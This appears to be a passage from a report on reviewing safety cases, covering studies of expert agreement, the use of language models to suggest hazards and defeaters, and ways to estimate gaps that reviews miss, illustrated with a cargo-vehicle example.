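*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) provides some evidence on whether experts agree about a defeater they have been shown. It used 171 defeaters that an earlier project had generated with a language model. The defeaters challenged two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. One was the objection that the collider relied completely on a single system to detect dangerous beam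 loss. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where in the case it lay and why it mattered.

Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed, and p_e is the share in which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters (56%) on why they mattered. Because both gave the top score to most defeaters, they would have agreed on 57% by chance, so kappa was −0.024. Kappa was no higher than 0.442 in any of the six comparisons.

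Judging by these numbers, two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a missing operator control is a serious objection. But kappa can be low when nearly all scores are the same, and the reviewers were judging how well each defeater was written, not whether the system was dangerous.

Reviewers can agree more often if they first settle what their terms mean. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 hazard assessments from car industry projects. After training on the definitions and on difficult examples, their reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries. They were checking existing assessments, which makes agreement easier, so not all of the difference is due to the training. Still, the cargo team would need only a morning to decide what counts as a cue or as enough time.

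### Language models as reviewers

Because reviews are slow and experts are scarce, several groups have tried using language models to suggest hazards and doubts. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of people affected by the app, then used the model to help merge the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They found some hazards they would not otherwise have expected, such as trails through ecologically sensitive areas. But they did not compare the list with one written by safety experts, so it is unclear what the model missed.

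The quality of models' output has varied in other studies, several of which *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises. In one, 64% of a model's answers about hazards contained something useful. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT produced for an STPA.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 19% to 37% of the generated scenarios made sense. The suggested safeguards were also heavily biased towards procedures, which are often things for a person to do. If the cargo team asked such a model for controls, it might get a long list of operator actions, none of them practicable. The list could hide the gap by making it look as though the team had many controls to choose from.

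Wu and colleagues tested nine models on rating how well people could avoid harm, which ISO 26262 calls controllability. Each model rated 1,000 test cases in which a car applied power when it should not have. It did this twice, once after seeing three examples and once after also being told to reason step by step. The score was macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight and is 1 for perfect answers. The models' best score for controllability was 0.216. A simple rule based only on whether a driver was present and whether the other road user was closer than a safe distance scored 0.145, higher than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and instructions.

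In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h when a pedestrian crossed 33 metres ahead. The experts thought almost any driver could avoid the collision, but the model rated the situation as difficult or impossible to control, which raised the required integrity level from B to D. That error was on the safe side, but others were not. When prompted to reason step by step, the models rated 41% of the cases that needed an integrity level as needing none, compared with 15% when given only the examples.

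These results cover a single malfunction in cars with conventional risk ratings. Stronger models have come out since the tests, so the scores may be well below what a team could get today. But until someone tests a newer model on the same kind of judgement, the cargo team should measure the operator's time instead of asking a model to estimate it.

Models can also review a finished safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) instructs a model to identify problems in the case and then look for defeaters. If the model finds no problems, it can skip the remaining steps and explain why the case is perfect. A model could wrongly do this for the cargo vehicle, because the vehicle's safety case would be tidy and consistent, with a control against each hazard. The problem is in the control room and between the hangars, and a model given only the document would need enough background knowledge to raise questions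 about those places.

Rohlinger and colleagues also trained software to score defeaters the way their reviewers had, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.84. The software could help a team sort hundreds of suggestions, but it learned to imitate the reviewers' judgements of quality, so it would reproduce any systematic errors in them. They cite work by Mallory Graydon suggesting that a generic search for defeaters may not be able to replace safety analysis.

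### Combining people and models

A model can be worth using even if it is no better than a person. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a person who finds 80% of hazards and a model that finds 70%. If they miss hazards independently, the model finds 14 of every 20 that the person misses, and together they find 94%. If they tend to miss the same hazards, the model might find only 3 of those 20, and together they would find 83%.

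The order of work probably affects how independent the engineers' analysis is from the model's. Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's draft tend to think within its categories, spend most of their effort checking what it found, and doubt any hazard it left out. Siddique suggests that people analyse the system first and then ask the model to look for gaps, or that both work separately and someone combines the results. Siddique bases the argument on research into automation bias, but it is a theory with estimated values and has not been tested in an experiment of Siddique's own. The suggestion takes little effort to follow, and a team could test it by having half its members see the draft first.

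The software that runs the model can introduce errors too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and found hazards such as an unlogged model call and a tampered system description that skewed the results. An honest mistake in the description would have a similar effect. If the cargo team wrote that "an operator supervises each vehicle at all times", the model would probably not suggest that nobody can see the vehicle between the hangars.

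### What a clean review leaves open

If a requirements review finds no missing controls, the design may be good or the reviewers may have overlooked a gap. Nobody knows how often a brainstorm misses something important, because the minutes record only what the participants thought of. Siddique points out that no one can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, and expects that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system.

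A team can roughly estimate how many gaps it has missed by having two panels review the requirements without talking to each other. Suppose the first panel finds 12 gaps and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first panel's 12, or two-thirds. If the second panel also found two-thirds of all the gaps, there are 15 in total. The panels have found 14 different gaps between them, so about one has not been found. The estimate will be too low if both panels tend to miss the same gaps, for example because neither includes anyone who has worked in the control room.

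Another option is to plant known gaps. The base could give reviewers a version of the safety case in which five operator controls cannot work, and count how many of the five they find. If they found only two, the duty holder would have good reason to doubt their clean report on the real safety case. Planted gaps may be easier to spot than real ones, so finding all five would be less informative.

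In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues leave the role of people in the system, including task analysis and evidence on human factors, to future work. A team could therefore fill in every part of the requirements template without anyone timing an operator.
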